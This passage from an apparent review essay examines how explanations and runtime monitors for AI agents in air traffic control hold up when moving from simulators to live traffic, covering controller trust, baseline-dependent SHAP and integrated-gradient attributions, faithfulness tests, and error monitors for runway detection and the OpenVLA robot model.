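Students may also be easier to mislead. When the algorithm's solution differed from their own, some participants, especially students, began to doubt themselves. Such doubt is useful when the algorithm is right but dangerous otherwise. The experiment did not test how often participants abandoned a correct solution.

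*Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* recruited 41 licensed controllers instead of students because the researchers believed that students' lack of practical experience had made earlier data less accurate. They did not test this belief. The ARTIMATION experts averaged 15 years of operational experience, but Cartocci and colleagues do not describe any of them as currently working with live traffic.

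### Explanations under time pressure

The Spanish project TAPAS recruited working controllers from ENAIRE, the country's air navigation provider. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-day simulation of a tool that detects conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and recommends clearances. The controllers used Spain's operational control system with recorded traffic, and another person played the pilots.

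A table showed which aircraft were in conflict, how much time remained and how close they would come, along with a ranked list of possible clearances. The tool did not explain how its AI component had chosen a clearance. The controllers said the information in the table was enough. They often had little time to act, and could usually judge a recommendation from their own experience. They wanted to see only one solution by default, with the option to look for more.

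Valle and colleagues also tested a planning tool for staff who manage traffic flows a day in advance. A separate explanation component showed what mattered to each decision and what would have favoured an alternative. These users had more time, but they still found some of the detail unnecessary for daily work and thought it would be more useful in training and certification. Participants in the ARTIMATION interviews likewise saw the heatmap as better suited to training and planning than to live control.

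Both groups in TAPAS cared more about whether the solutions worked than about how the AI had reached them. The flow managers already trusted an algorithm that allocates delays, although they could not see how it worked, because it solved their problem. A good record is a reasonable basis for trust while conditions stay the same, but it is weaker evidence once the traffic changes.

A 2025 study by Fennedy and colleagues, as summarised by Cartocci and colleagues, found that explanations were most valuable when controllers disagreed with the system or had to document a decision. When the advice matched their expectations, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload. But if the system and the controller both rely on an outdated flight plan, the controller may agree with a bad clearance and so have no reason to ask for an explanation.

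### From controlling to monitoring

TAPAS tested three levels of automation. The controller initiates every action at the lower two levels, while at the highest the system acts and the controller monitors it. Controllers had mixed views of the highest level and feared they would gradually lose the skills needed to take over, particularly in complex situations.

The case study's trial would leave the decision with the controller, but a controller who accepts almost every recommendation may end up mostly monitoring. In a simulator study, *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) found that controllers detected conflicts later when they only monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it, particularly when traffic was heavy. Even a short delay can matter, because the gap between two aircraft flying towards each other at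 450 knots each shrinks by 15 nautical miles in a minute.

That experiment examined a proposal for pilots to take over responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart, so the controllers were monitoring other people's decisions. Monitoring an AI agent may differ; for example, controllers may trust it more or less than they trust pilots. However, a recent systematic review, *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks as one of the ways attention fails in air traffic control.

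Controllers can also rely too much on a tool while they are still in charge. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for dealing with conflicts in simulated traffic. It improved their performance and reduced their workload when it worked reliably. When the aid was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it, probably because they searched less carefully when they expected the aid to find conflicts for them.

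TAPAS provides some evidence in the other direction, because controllers detected every malfunction the researchers staged at the highest level of automation and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this because the participants were well trained. They do not report how many malfunctions they staged. If there were ten independent ones, detecting all ten would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 26%. People testing a prototype for three days may also be more alert to faults than people who have watched it work well for months.

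### When controllers stop trusting a tool

Controllers can also rely on a tool too little. One participant in the Hawk and Falcon study described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Valle and colleagues found that trust built slowly and could disappear quickly after a serious failure. If an agent made several mistakes early in a live trial, controllers might dismiss its later advice even when it was right.

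Controllers already work with imperfect tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two UK operations rooms and spoke to 12 controllers about the software they use, including a tool that predicts conflicts. One controller recalled that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts the tool displayed for it "were never conflicts". The controller had learned to pick out the real ones. Another thought the tool was right about 90% of the time and knew when to be careful with it.

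Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map of "trust contours", which separate situations where a tool is dependable from those where it is not. Controllers learn the contours through daily use and by sharing tips with colleagues. Teams on different shifts may use the same tool in different ways. A controller new to an agent would lack this knowledge and would gain only part of it from a few days in a simulator.

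What controllers learn about an agent can also become outdated. Suppose they learn that it is too cautious when one aircraft slowly catches up with another, so they routinely ignore its advice to separate them. If a new version advises separation only when the risk is real, ignoring that advice becomes dangerous. A change in traffic could have the same effect without any change to the agent.

### How much a simulator can capture

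One argument for simulator studies is that qualified controllers bring their real skills and habits with them. TAPAS gave controllers a familiar control system and recorded traffic. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes a NASA simulation in which 15 active and recently retired controllers and supervisors worked with automated separation in bad weather and under time constraints. Researchers can also repeat the same conflict with different controllers or make a tool fail without endangering anyone.

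Metzger and Parasuraman's simulator experiments found late detection and problems with unreliable automation, so a simulator can reveal how people respond to automation if the experiment is designed to test it. The Hawk and Falcon study and ARTIMATION mainly tested whether controllers understood and liked what they saw. Neither measured whether controllers accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

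A well-designed simulator study could measure that, including under time pressure. It would be less informative about habits that form over months, or about how controllers behave when a mistake could kill people. Even TAPAS left out the second controller who would normally help with planning, which may have changed the workload and the chance of catching an error.

Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that simulators cannot fully reproduce the pressure and unpredictability of live operations, and they call for live or shadow trials. A shadow trial would test the agent and its explanations on real traffic, but nobody would act on the agent's recommendations, so the trial could not show how much controllers would rely on them when directing real aircraft.

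## Feature attributions on data unlike the test data

Controllers can judge whether an explanation makes sense to them, but not whether it is faithful to the agent. Engineers have to test faithfulness on the agent itself. Feature attributions, a type of explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output, are suited to such tests.

The Turing Institute's case study recommends two attribution methods, integrated gradients and permutation importance. A Vienna thesis applied a third, SHAP, to air traffic agents in 2026. Each method scores an input by comparing its actual value with a reference value. If the reference value comes from simulated traffic, the explanation of a live recommendation depends on both the simulator and the agent.

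### How the three methods work

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output over a set of background cases.

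The software starts with every input filled in from the background data. It then sets the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much the average output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The score for input *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

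where *N* is the set of all *p* inputs and *v*(*T*) is the average output when the inputs in *T* have their actual values and the rest come from the background. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible sets *T*, and each further input doubles the number, so the software often works from a sample of them.

Integrated gradients needs only one comparison case, called the baseline. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the output *f* is to each input:

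$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the agent's output on the actual inputs and its output on a baseline. A common baseline sets every input to zero. If one input is the distance in miles between two aircraft, that baseline puts both aircraft in the same place. If the engineers have rescaled the inputs so that zero means the training average, the baseline is average simulated traffic, even when the agent is handling live flights.

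Permutation importance measures how important an input is across a whole dataset, not in a single case. Engineers measure the model's performance, shuffle one input's values among the cases, and measure again. A larger drop in performance means the input is more important.

Shuffling an input's values can produce impossible traffic situations. The published Bluebird agent's inputs include the turn an aircraft needs to head for its next waypoint and the turn it needs to head for the waypoint after that. On a straight stretch of route, these two turns are the same for an aircraft on the centreline. Shuffling one of them could pair a turn of 0 degrees with a turn of 90 degrees. The agent would still produce an output, although its training included no such case.

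*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows how shuffling an input distorts importance scores. In its example, two inputs rise and fall together, so the data lie close to a diagonal line. Shuffling one input scatters the test points over the whole square, including corners where the model has no data, and its predictions there can make an irrelevant input look important. SHAP can also create impossible cases, because it combines some values from the actual case with others from the background data.

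*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes shuffles that keep the data realistic and reports that they identify the important variables much more accurately. But keeping shuffled traffic realistic requires learning from data which values occur together, and combinations common in a simulator may be rare in live traffic.

### The same recommendation with two explanations

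Suppose an agent recommends a turn when a score is high enough, and the score is

$$\text{turn score} = 3 - 0.1 \times \text{separation} + 0.02 \times \text{turn needed}$$

with separation in miles and the turn needed to reach the next waypoint in degrees. For a linear score with independent inputs, the SHAP value of each input is its weight multiplied by the difference between its actual value and its background mean. For separation, that is −0.1 × (separation − background mean).

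Suppose an aircraft is 8 miles from another and needs a 30-degree turn to reach its waypoint. The average turn needed is 10 degrees in both background datasets, but the average separation is 20 miles in the simulator and 8 miles in the live sector.

| Background data | Average score | From separation | From turn needed | Score for this aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, mean separation 20 miles | 1.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 2.8 |
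| Live, mean separation 8 miles | 2.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 2.8 |

The agent, the situation and the recommendation are the same in both rows. The agent appears to recommend the turn mainly because the other aircraft is close when the background is simulated, but the other aircraft appears irrelevant when the background is live. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives separation a score of −0.8, as if the distance counted against turning.

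Each of these numbers correctly describes a different comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that attributions should depend on the baseline, and that this dependence is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only possible one. It also cites an experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' scores.

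That defence is sound for an engineer who knows which comparison the software makes, but a controller would probably take a highlighted aircraft as the reason for the recommendation. Using live background data would not necessarily help, because in a sector where aircraft are often 8 miles apart, the explanations would omit a separation of 8 miles just because it is normal there.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives a similar example with a model that adds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a background of zeros, each number's score equals the number. With random background values between 0 and 10, the average output is about 20, and all four scores are negative.

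Tests in the simulator are unlikely to expose the problem. *RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect when its distribution matches that of the training data, but matters when the two differ substantially. Engineers could therefore try many samples of simulated traffic as reference data, get nearly the same explanations each time, and conclude that the choice does not matter.

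Permutation importance depends on how much an input varies in the reference data. For a linear score, shuffling an input with weight *w* and standard deviation σ produces a mean squared change in the output of 2*w*²σ². If separation has a standard deviation of 10 miles in the simulator and 2 miles in the live sector, its importance by this measure is 25 times lower in the live sector, even though the agent hasn't changed.

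### Attributions for agents in BlueSky-Gym

BlueSky-Gym is a set of simulated environments for training air traffic agents. The paper that introduced it, *BlueSky-Gym*, explains that many research groups build their own simulators and scenarios, which leaves no common basis for comparing their results.

*Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) used these environments to test three types of explanation. Saliency maps based on SHAP show which aircraft influenced a decision most. Action heatmaps show where the agent would switch from one action to another as the situation changes. The third type is built into the agent, which combines several specialised policies and uses readable rules to show whether it is following its route or avoiding traffic.

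Hamm showed the explanations to 26 people from industry and research. Their understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task. Trust in the agent's decisions rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale, and satisfaction was mildly positive.

The abstract of Hamm's thesis reports no test outside the simulator. Hamm also built a more realistic environment with waypoints, restricted airspace and several competing objectives, but describes it as a foundation for future tests.

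Like SHAP, the saliency maps depend on background data. An action heatmap needs no background sample, but plotting a policy with many inputs in two dimensions requires fixing the other inputs at chosen values. If those values are typical of the simulation, the heatmap may put the boundary between "turn" and "no turn" in the wrong place for live traffic.

### Testing faithfulness by deletion

A common test of an attribution's faithfulness is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and see how much the output changes. If the scores are faithful, the output should change a lot.

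Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran deletion tests on a language model, BERT, that they had trained to classify reviews by sentiment. They used six collections of reviews. Each model trained on one collection and explained its predictions for that collection and two others. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the model's confidence when the test masks the highlighted words:

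$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus R)\bigr)$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's original prediction for the text *x*, and *R* is the set of highlighted words. They rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it over tests that masked the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also ran the test with randomly chosen words.

The table gives the results for a model trained on Yelp business reviews. The attribution method DeepLift compares the model's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. Scaled attention multiplies the model's attention to each word by a gradient.

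| Test reviews | Model's F1 score | Random words | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST film reviews | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's faithfulness score rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23 on unfamiliar reviews, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected it to fall. The score for random words rose by the same amount, so DeepLift's advantage stayed at 0.04. The model may have been less certain about film reviews, so that masking any words changed its prediction more.

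The methods sometimes did no better than choosing words at random. When a model trained on musical instrument reviews classified grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for unscaled attention. Only scaled attention consistently beat the random baseline. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats that baseline.

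The same precaution would suit an air traffic agent. If storm detours made its policy sensitive to small changes in any input, a deletion test without a random comparison could show higher faithfulness while the agent was becoming less reliable.

Deletion tests must also replace the inputs they remove. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that the altered inputs may no longer resemble the training data. It describes a deliberately absurd attribution method, Fake-CAM, that outperformed leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics. In air traffic, replacing a removed separation value with a typical one from simulation could create the same impossible combinations as shuffling.

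### Whether attributions reveal an unsuspected shortcut

An agent that exploits a quirk of its simulator may do well until it meets live traffic without that quirk. Explanations would be valuable if they could expose such a shortcut before the trial, when nobody yet knows what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by building shortcuts into image classifiers. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. In some training sets, one class of images always carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the model predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

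They then measured how closely each explanation matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For bone age, integrated gradients scored 0.67 when the model relied on the tag and 0.46 when it did not. For dog breeds, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, so an engineer would have seen the tag highlighted almost equally in both models. The methods did poorly at showing any reliance on the blur.

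The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were warned about possible shortcuts. Those who were not warned gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested, so the explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only people who used a method that tests for concepts chosen by the user gave it a median rating of 2.

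*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a different measure for comparing all types of explanation method.

In air traffic, feature attributions may be unable to reveal the most troubling shortcut. They divide credit among the agent's inputs, so they cannot show that the published agent depends on an assumption about speed, because speed is not one of its inputs.

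### How much faithfulness falls as data drift

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) directly measured a loss of faithfulness in explanations of a fraud detector's scores. Ozechi trained the detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and tested it on four later periods. The explanations ranked the inputs behind each score. To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked inputs with their median values from the training period and measured how much the score changed. The change fell from 3.49% in the first test period to 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%.

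The detector itself got worse faster, with its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, falling from 0.27 to 0.20. Ordinary performance monitoring would therefore have revealed a problem in this case. The ranking of the inputs, however, barely changed, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that explanations are still as faithful as before.

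Some of the 9.1% may come from how the test measures faithfulness. In a linear score, replacing an input with its median changes the output by the input's weight times its distance from the median. If later transactions were closer to the old medians, measured faithfulness would fall even if the explanations were as good as before.

Ozechi's clearer result is that explanations from the original detector were only 72% to 77% as faithful to updated detectors as fresh explanations were. The old explanations still did about 14 to 16 times better than random choices. If engineers released a new version of the air traffic agent, they would have to regenerate its explanations and test them again. Ozechi studied one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, so the percentages do not carry over to air traffic.

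*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a different type of explainer, one that learns a dictionary of patterns in a language model's internal activity. The paper derives an upper limit on how much faithfulness the explainer can lose, and this limit rises as the new activity differs more from the old. In tests on two language models, text from a later period produced the smallest loss, while text on other subjects and text designed to mislead the model produced larger losses. This suggests testing explanations under both mild and severe shifts, since a single result for "live conditions" could hide a wide range of losses.

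A faithful explanation does not correct a model's errors. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a neural network learned to predict house prices from data on middle-income areas, and a simple linear model learned to imitate the network. The linear model made larger errors than the network on familiar data, but smaller errors on the 10% of homes in the highest-income areas. The network had become unreliable for those homes, so matching it closely did not indicate accuracy.

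### Why an explanation changes

Suppose separation gets a score of +1.2 in simulation and zero in live use. The engineers need to know whether the agent is treating separation differently or whether only the background has changed. For a linear score with weight *w*, input *x* and background mean μ, the change in the SHAP value splits into three parts:

$$\Delta\phi = \underbrace{\Delta w\,(x_{\text{live}} - \mu_{\text{live}})}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{w_{\text{sim}}\,\Delta x}_{\text{situation}} - \underbrace{w_{\text{sim}}\,\Delta\mu}_{\text{background}}$$

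In the earlier example, μ falls from 20 to 8 while the weight and the situation stay the same, so the entire change of −1.2 comes from the background, not from the agent's reasoning. A change in the model part is useful to know about because it means the agent now weights separation differently.

A neural network has no single weight for each input, so its sensitivity to separation may differ in crowded traffic even when its parameters are unchanged. Engineers can find out why attributions changed by varying one thing at a time. If they explain a fixed set of archived situations with the same frozen policy and a new background, any systematic change comes from the background. They can also keep the old background and explain live situations, in which case any difference comes from how the policy responds to those situations.

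They would also have to allow for random variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies three sources: the sampling of input combinations, the sampling of background data and the training of the model. *RoSHAP* (2026) reports that different random seeds or data splits can produce substantially different rankings. Repeating the calculation on unchanged simulated traffic would show how much variation to expect without any shift.

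Relabelling the parts of an input can also make a model's reasoning appear to change. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, studied models that classify networks of connected points. When they randomly renumbered the points without changing the network, the most important connections appeared, on a standard measure, to lose 69% of their importance in synthetic data and 83% in real transaction networks. Grouping connections by their position in the network removed this false change.

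A sector-wide air traffic agent could have this problem because aircraft constantly enter and leave, so the third aircraft on its list may be a different flight ten minutes later. It would make more sense to compare attributions by role, such as "nearest aircraft ahead on the same route", than by place on the list.

### Changes in attributions as a warning

Attributions' sensitivity to shift can be an advantage. If explanations in live use start to differ from those in simulation, engineers could treat the change as a warning, without waiting to learn which recommendations were wrong.

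In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) built an alarm for changes in how data affect a model. They calculate SHAP values for reference data and new data, then train a second model to tell the two sets of values apart. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the new data affect the original model in the same way as the reference data.

This method can detect changes that simple checks of the inputs miss. In one test, the researchers raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2 without changing the distribution of either. Testing each input separately showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.33 and 0.60), but both sets of SHAP values had changed (*p* below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). The method also did not respond to a shift in an input the model did not use, which a detector of unfamiliar data might have flagged. On real data, it distinguished commuters in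 California from those in other states and Puerto Rico. The distinction was clearest for Puerto Rico, where the method identified citizenship status as the main difference.

This works only if the background stays fixed. In the turn-score example, the average SHAP value for separation is zero in the simulator. Live traffic with an average separation of 8 miles raises it to +1.2 if engineers keep the simulated background. If they switch to a live background, the average returns to zero and the shift no longer shows. A live background may therefore be the wrong choice for the alarm, even though it makes explanations relevant to a controller.

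For a frozen model and a fixed background, exact SHAP values depend only on the inputs. The alarm can therefore highlight input changes that matter to the model, but it cannot detect a hazard that leaves the inputs unchanged. It would miss the aircraft flying 20 knots too fast as long as its position looked normal. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance.

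A change in the explanation may also be harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs. If the inputs swap ranges, their contributions change, but the distribution of predictions stays the same.

Szandala and Raczkowski tested whether attributions warn of a model's failure early enough. Their model outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time, and they measured the time between the attributions raising an alarm and this guarantee failing. The model could often recognise a network from either of two patterns, A and B. As A faded, the attributions could shift to B while the predictions were still correct. They ran each scenario 30 times and tracked how much importance the original connections lost.

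| Change in the data | Median warning before the guarantee failed |
|---|---|
| Pattern A gradually thins out | 9 steps |
| Points in pattern A disappear | 13 steps |
| Points disappear while irrelevant ones appear | 8 steps |
| Pattern A's connections move to new points | 14 steps too late |
| Both patterns collapse suddenly | 1 step too late |
| Harmless change | No alarms, as intended |
| Background connections become denser | No alarms, although the guarantee failed in all 30 runs |

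A second signal, which tracked how importance was distributed among types of connection, detected the denser background and gave early warning when connections moved. The researchers added it after the first signal had failed when connections moved, so it needs a fresh test. Monitors that used only the network's structure also detected the denser background, in 97% to 100% of runs, but at the default threshold one of them raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs.

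The early warning also depended on the model having a fallback. When points in pattern A disappeared, the warning came a median of 29 steps in advance for models that could cope well without A. Across the gradual scenarios, it typically came 3.5 steps too late for models that could not cope. The published air traffic agent has a single input for the distance between its two aircraft. If that input goes stale, the agent probably has no equally good substitute, so its attributions may give no advance warning.

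Attributions can stay the same while a model fails. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added artificial noise to datasets on subjects such as credit and criminal justice. They ranked inputs by importance using TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. The ranking of the most important inputs could remain stable while performance collapsed and false positives rose for protected groups. They therefore combine attributions with a drift detector and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, and call for an audit if any of the three raises an alarm.

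Attributions may be more useful for finding the cause of a shift that another monitor has detected. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that changes in SHAP values helped identify why supply-chain forecasts had drifted, and guided repairs better than forecast errors alone. *ShapShift* (2026) applied Shapley values to changes in the make-up of a population. On five real datasets, the scores reliably tracked how much each change affected the model's average prediction. If a monitor flagged unusual traffic in a live trial, a similar analysis could show whether aircraft spacing or route deviations had the larger effect on the agent's recommendations.

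## Runtime monitors for camera-based landing and for robots

Monitors similar to those proposed for the air traffic agent have been tested on robots and on a camera-based landing system for aircraft. These tests also used simulators or recorded data, but they measured how many errors the monitors caught and how often the monitors interrupted a working system.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing. The landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image, so an error in locating the runway causes an error in the position. The researchers added three monitors to the network.

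### Three monitors for a runway detector

An operational-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is in a situation the system was meant for. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or banking by more than 10 degrees. The stated domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check for it because the data included no weather information.

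The out-of-distribution detector measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these falls among the most extreme values in the training images, such as the outermost 1%.

The out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values after the network has processed the image. It stores the ranges these values took during correct detections in training, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them. Like the value estimate and policy entropy of the air traffic agent, it depends on the network it is supposed to check.

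All the images in the experiment were synthetic. The network was trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio, and the test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The dataset also contains real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because a network trained only on synthetic images would have needed further adaptation. The results therefore do not show how well the monitors work on real camera images. If real images were consistently darker or had softer edges than synthetic ones, the out-of-distribution detector might reject most of them.

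In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) worked on this gap for the runway detector itself. They combined images from a commercial flight simulator with a few real ones and found that standard detection models could be accurate with this mix. They also tested the models on night-time images, which the real data did not include. A monitor would need a similar test, because a network can adapt to real images while its monitor still uses limits set on synthetic ones.

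### How a distance-based detector scores an image

Checking four image properties one at a time is simple but can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Many out-of-distribution detectors instead treat each image as a point in a high-dimensional space and measure how far it lies from the training images. The coordinates usually come from one of the network's last layers, so images that the network processes similarly lie close together.

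One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If *z* is the new image's position, μ is the average position of the training images and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they spread out, the distance is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 5 units from the average along the first coordinate scores 5, while one 5 units away along the second scores 0.5. A classifier with several classes uses the distance to the nearest class average.

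*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) points out that this method assumes the points in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, which may not be true. For example, if the training images formed two clusters, one of desert runways and one of forest runways, the average would lie between them. An image there would get a low score even though it resembled nothing in the training set.

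A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the *k*-th closest training image. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses this distance directly as the score. With *k* = 10, the image between the clusters would get a high score because its ten nearest neighbours would all be far away.

Engineers still have to choose the distance at which the detector raises an alarm, and a threshold set on synthetic images may not suit real ones.

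Dario and colleagues would class both methods as out-of-model-scope monitors when the coordinates come from inside the network. A large distance could mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misinterpreted an ordinary one, and the score does not distinguish the two.

### What the landing monitors caught

Dario and colleagues used a strict standard that counted a prediction as an error unless the predicted runway overlapped closely with the true one. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. They report each outcome as a share of all images, and the table converts these shares into detection rates, false-alarm rates and precision.

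| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

About 20% of the images had errors, so rejecting images at random would give about the same precision. On this test, the operational-domain monitor and the out-of-distribution detector identified errors little better than chance. The operational-domain monitor may still be useful, since designers may want to reject images from outside the domain even if the network handles them correctly.

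Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught almost as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. The combination caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The researchers consider the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

They then degraded the test images to imitate bad weather and camera faults. The position data stayed the same, so this tested only the other two monitors.

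| Images | Network errors | Out-of-distribution: detection / false alarms | Out-of-model-scope: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Light random noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy random noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The out-of-distribution detector caught every error in noisy images by rejecting virtually all of the images. That is reasonable under heavy noise, when the network was usually wrong, but under light noise the network was still right on 68% of images. Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate because they consider these conditions rare.

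Under heavy noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor missed 94% of the errors, possibly because it checks only the runways that the network detects and has nothing to check when the network finds none. The same noise disabled both the network and its monitor, which is also the worst case for the air traffic agent.

### Harmless surprises and familiar failures

The fog results show that unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of error. Heavy fog raised the network's error rate from 20% to 29%, but it raised the share of images that the out-of-distribution detector rejected from 19% to 95%. The network would have answered correctly on most of those rejected images.

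Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, found the same in a simpler system. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many settings, the pole stayed upright even though the motion was very unlike the training data. The network performed well on average when the mass changed, but did worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths. A detector that flags unfamiliar motion would have raised alarms in both the harmless and the dangerous cases.

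Errors on familiar inputs are harder to catch. In the landing test without added fog or noise, about 80% of the network's errors were on images whose four properties all looked normal. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, but the out-of-distribution detector rejected about 19% of images with or without it, presumably because the blur left the four properties within their limits.

### Warnings from inside a robot's policy

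A monitor has more time to catch a failure in a robot than in a single image, because a failing attempt often starts well and goes wrong over many steps. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tried to detect such failures from the internal activity of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions.

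They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. They recorded the activity in one of the model's layers at each step, then fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step just before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen earlier step. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On failed attempts with the black rectangle, the best of three layers reached 0.972. A simpler monitor, which measured how much the model's actions varied when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496.

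The test conditions closely matched those used to fit the monitor, with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren applied the monitor to images with a shifted camera view instead of a black rectangle, the AUROC fell to 0.689. When they shifted the colours instead, none of the 100 attempts failed, so there was nothing to detect. That is surprising, since 43 of the 100 attempts with normal images failed.

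Good ranking did not prevent frequent warnings. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from attempts with normal images, and the best monitor still averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt on those same attempts. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the robot often failed with normal images too. But false alarms add up when a monitor checks repeatedly. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, a monitor that checks an air traffic sector every six seconds would give about six false alarms an hour.

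Mahato and Ren list what a test for deployment would still require:

- new starting positions and random seeds, so that the monitor faces attempts it has not in effect seen before
- a threshold set on separate normal data, and measurements of false alarms, missed failures and usable warning time
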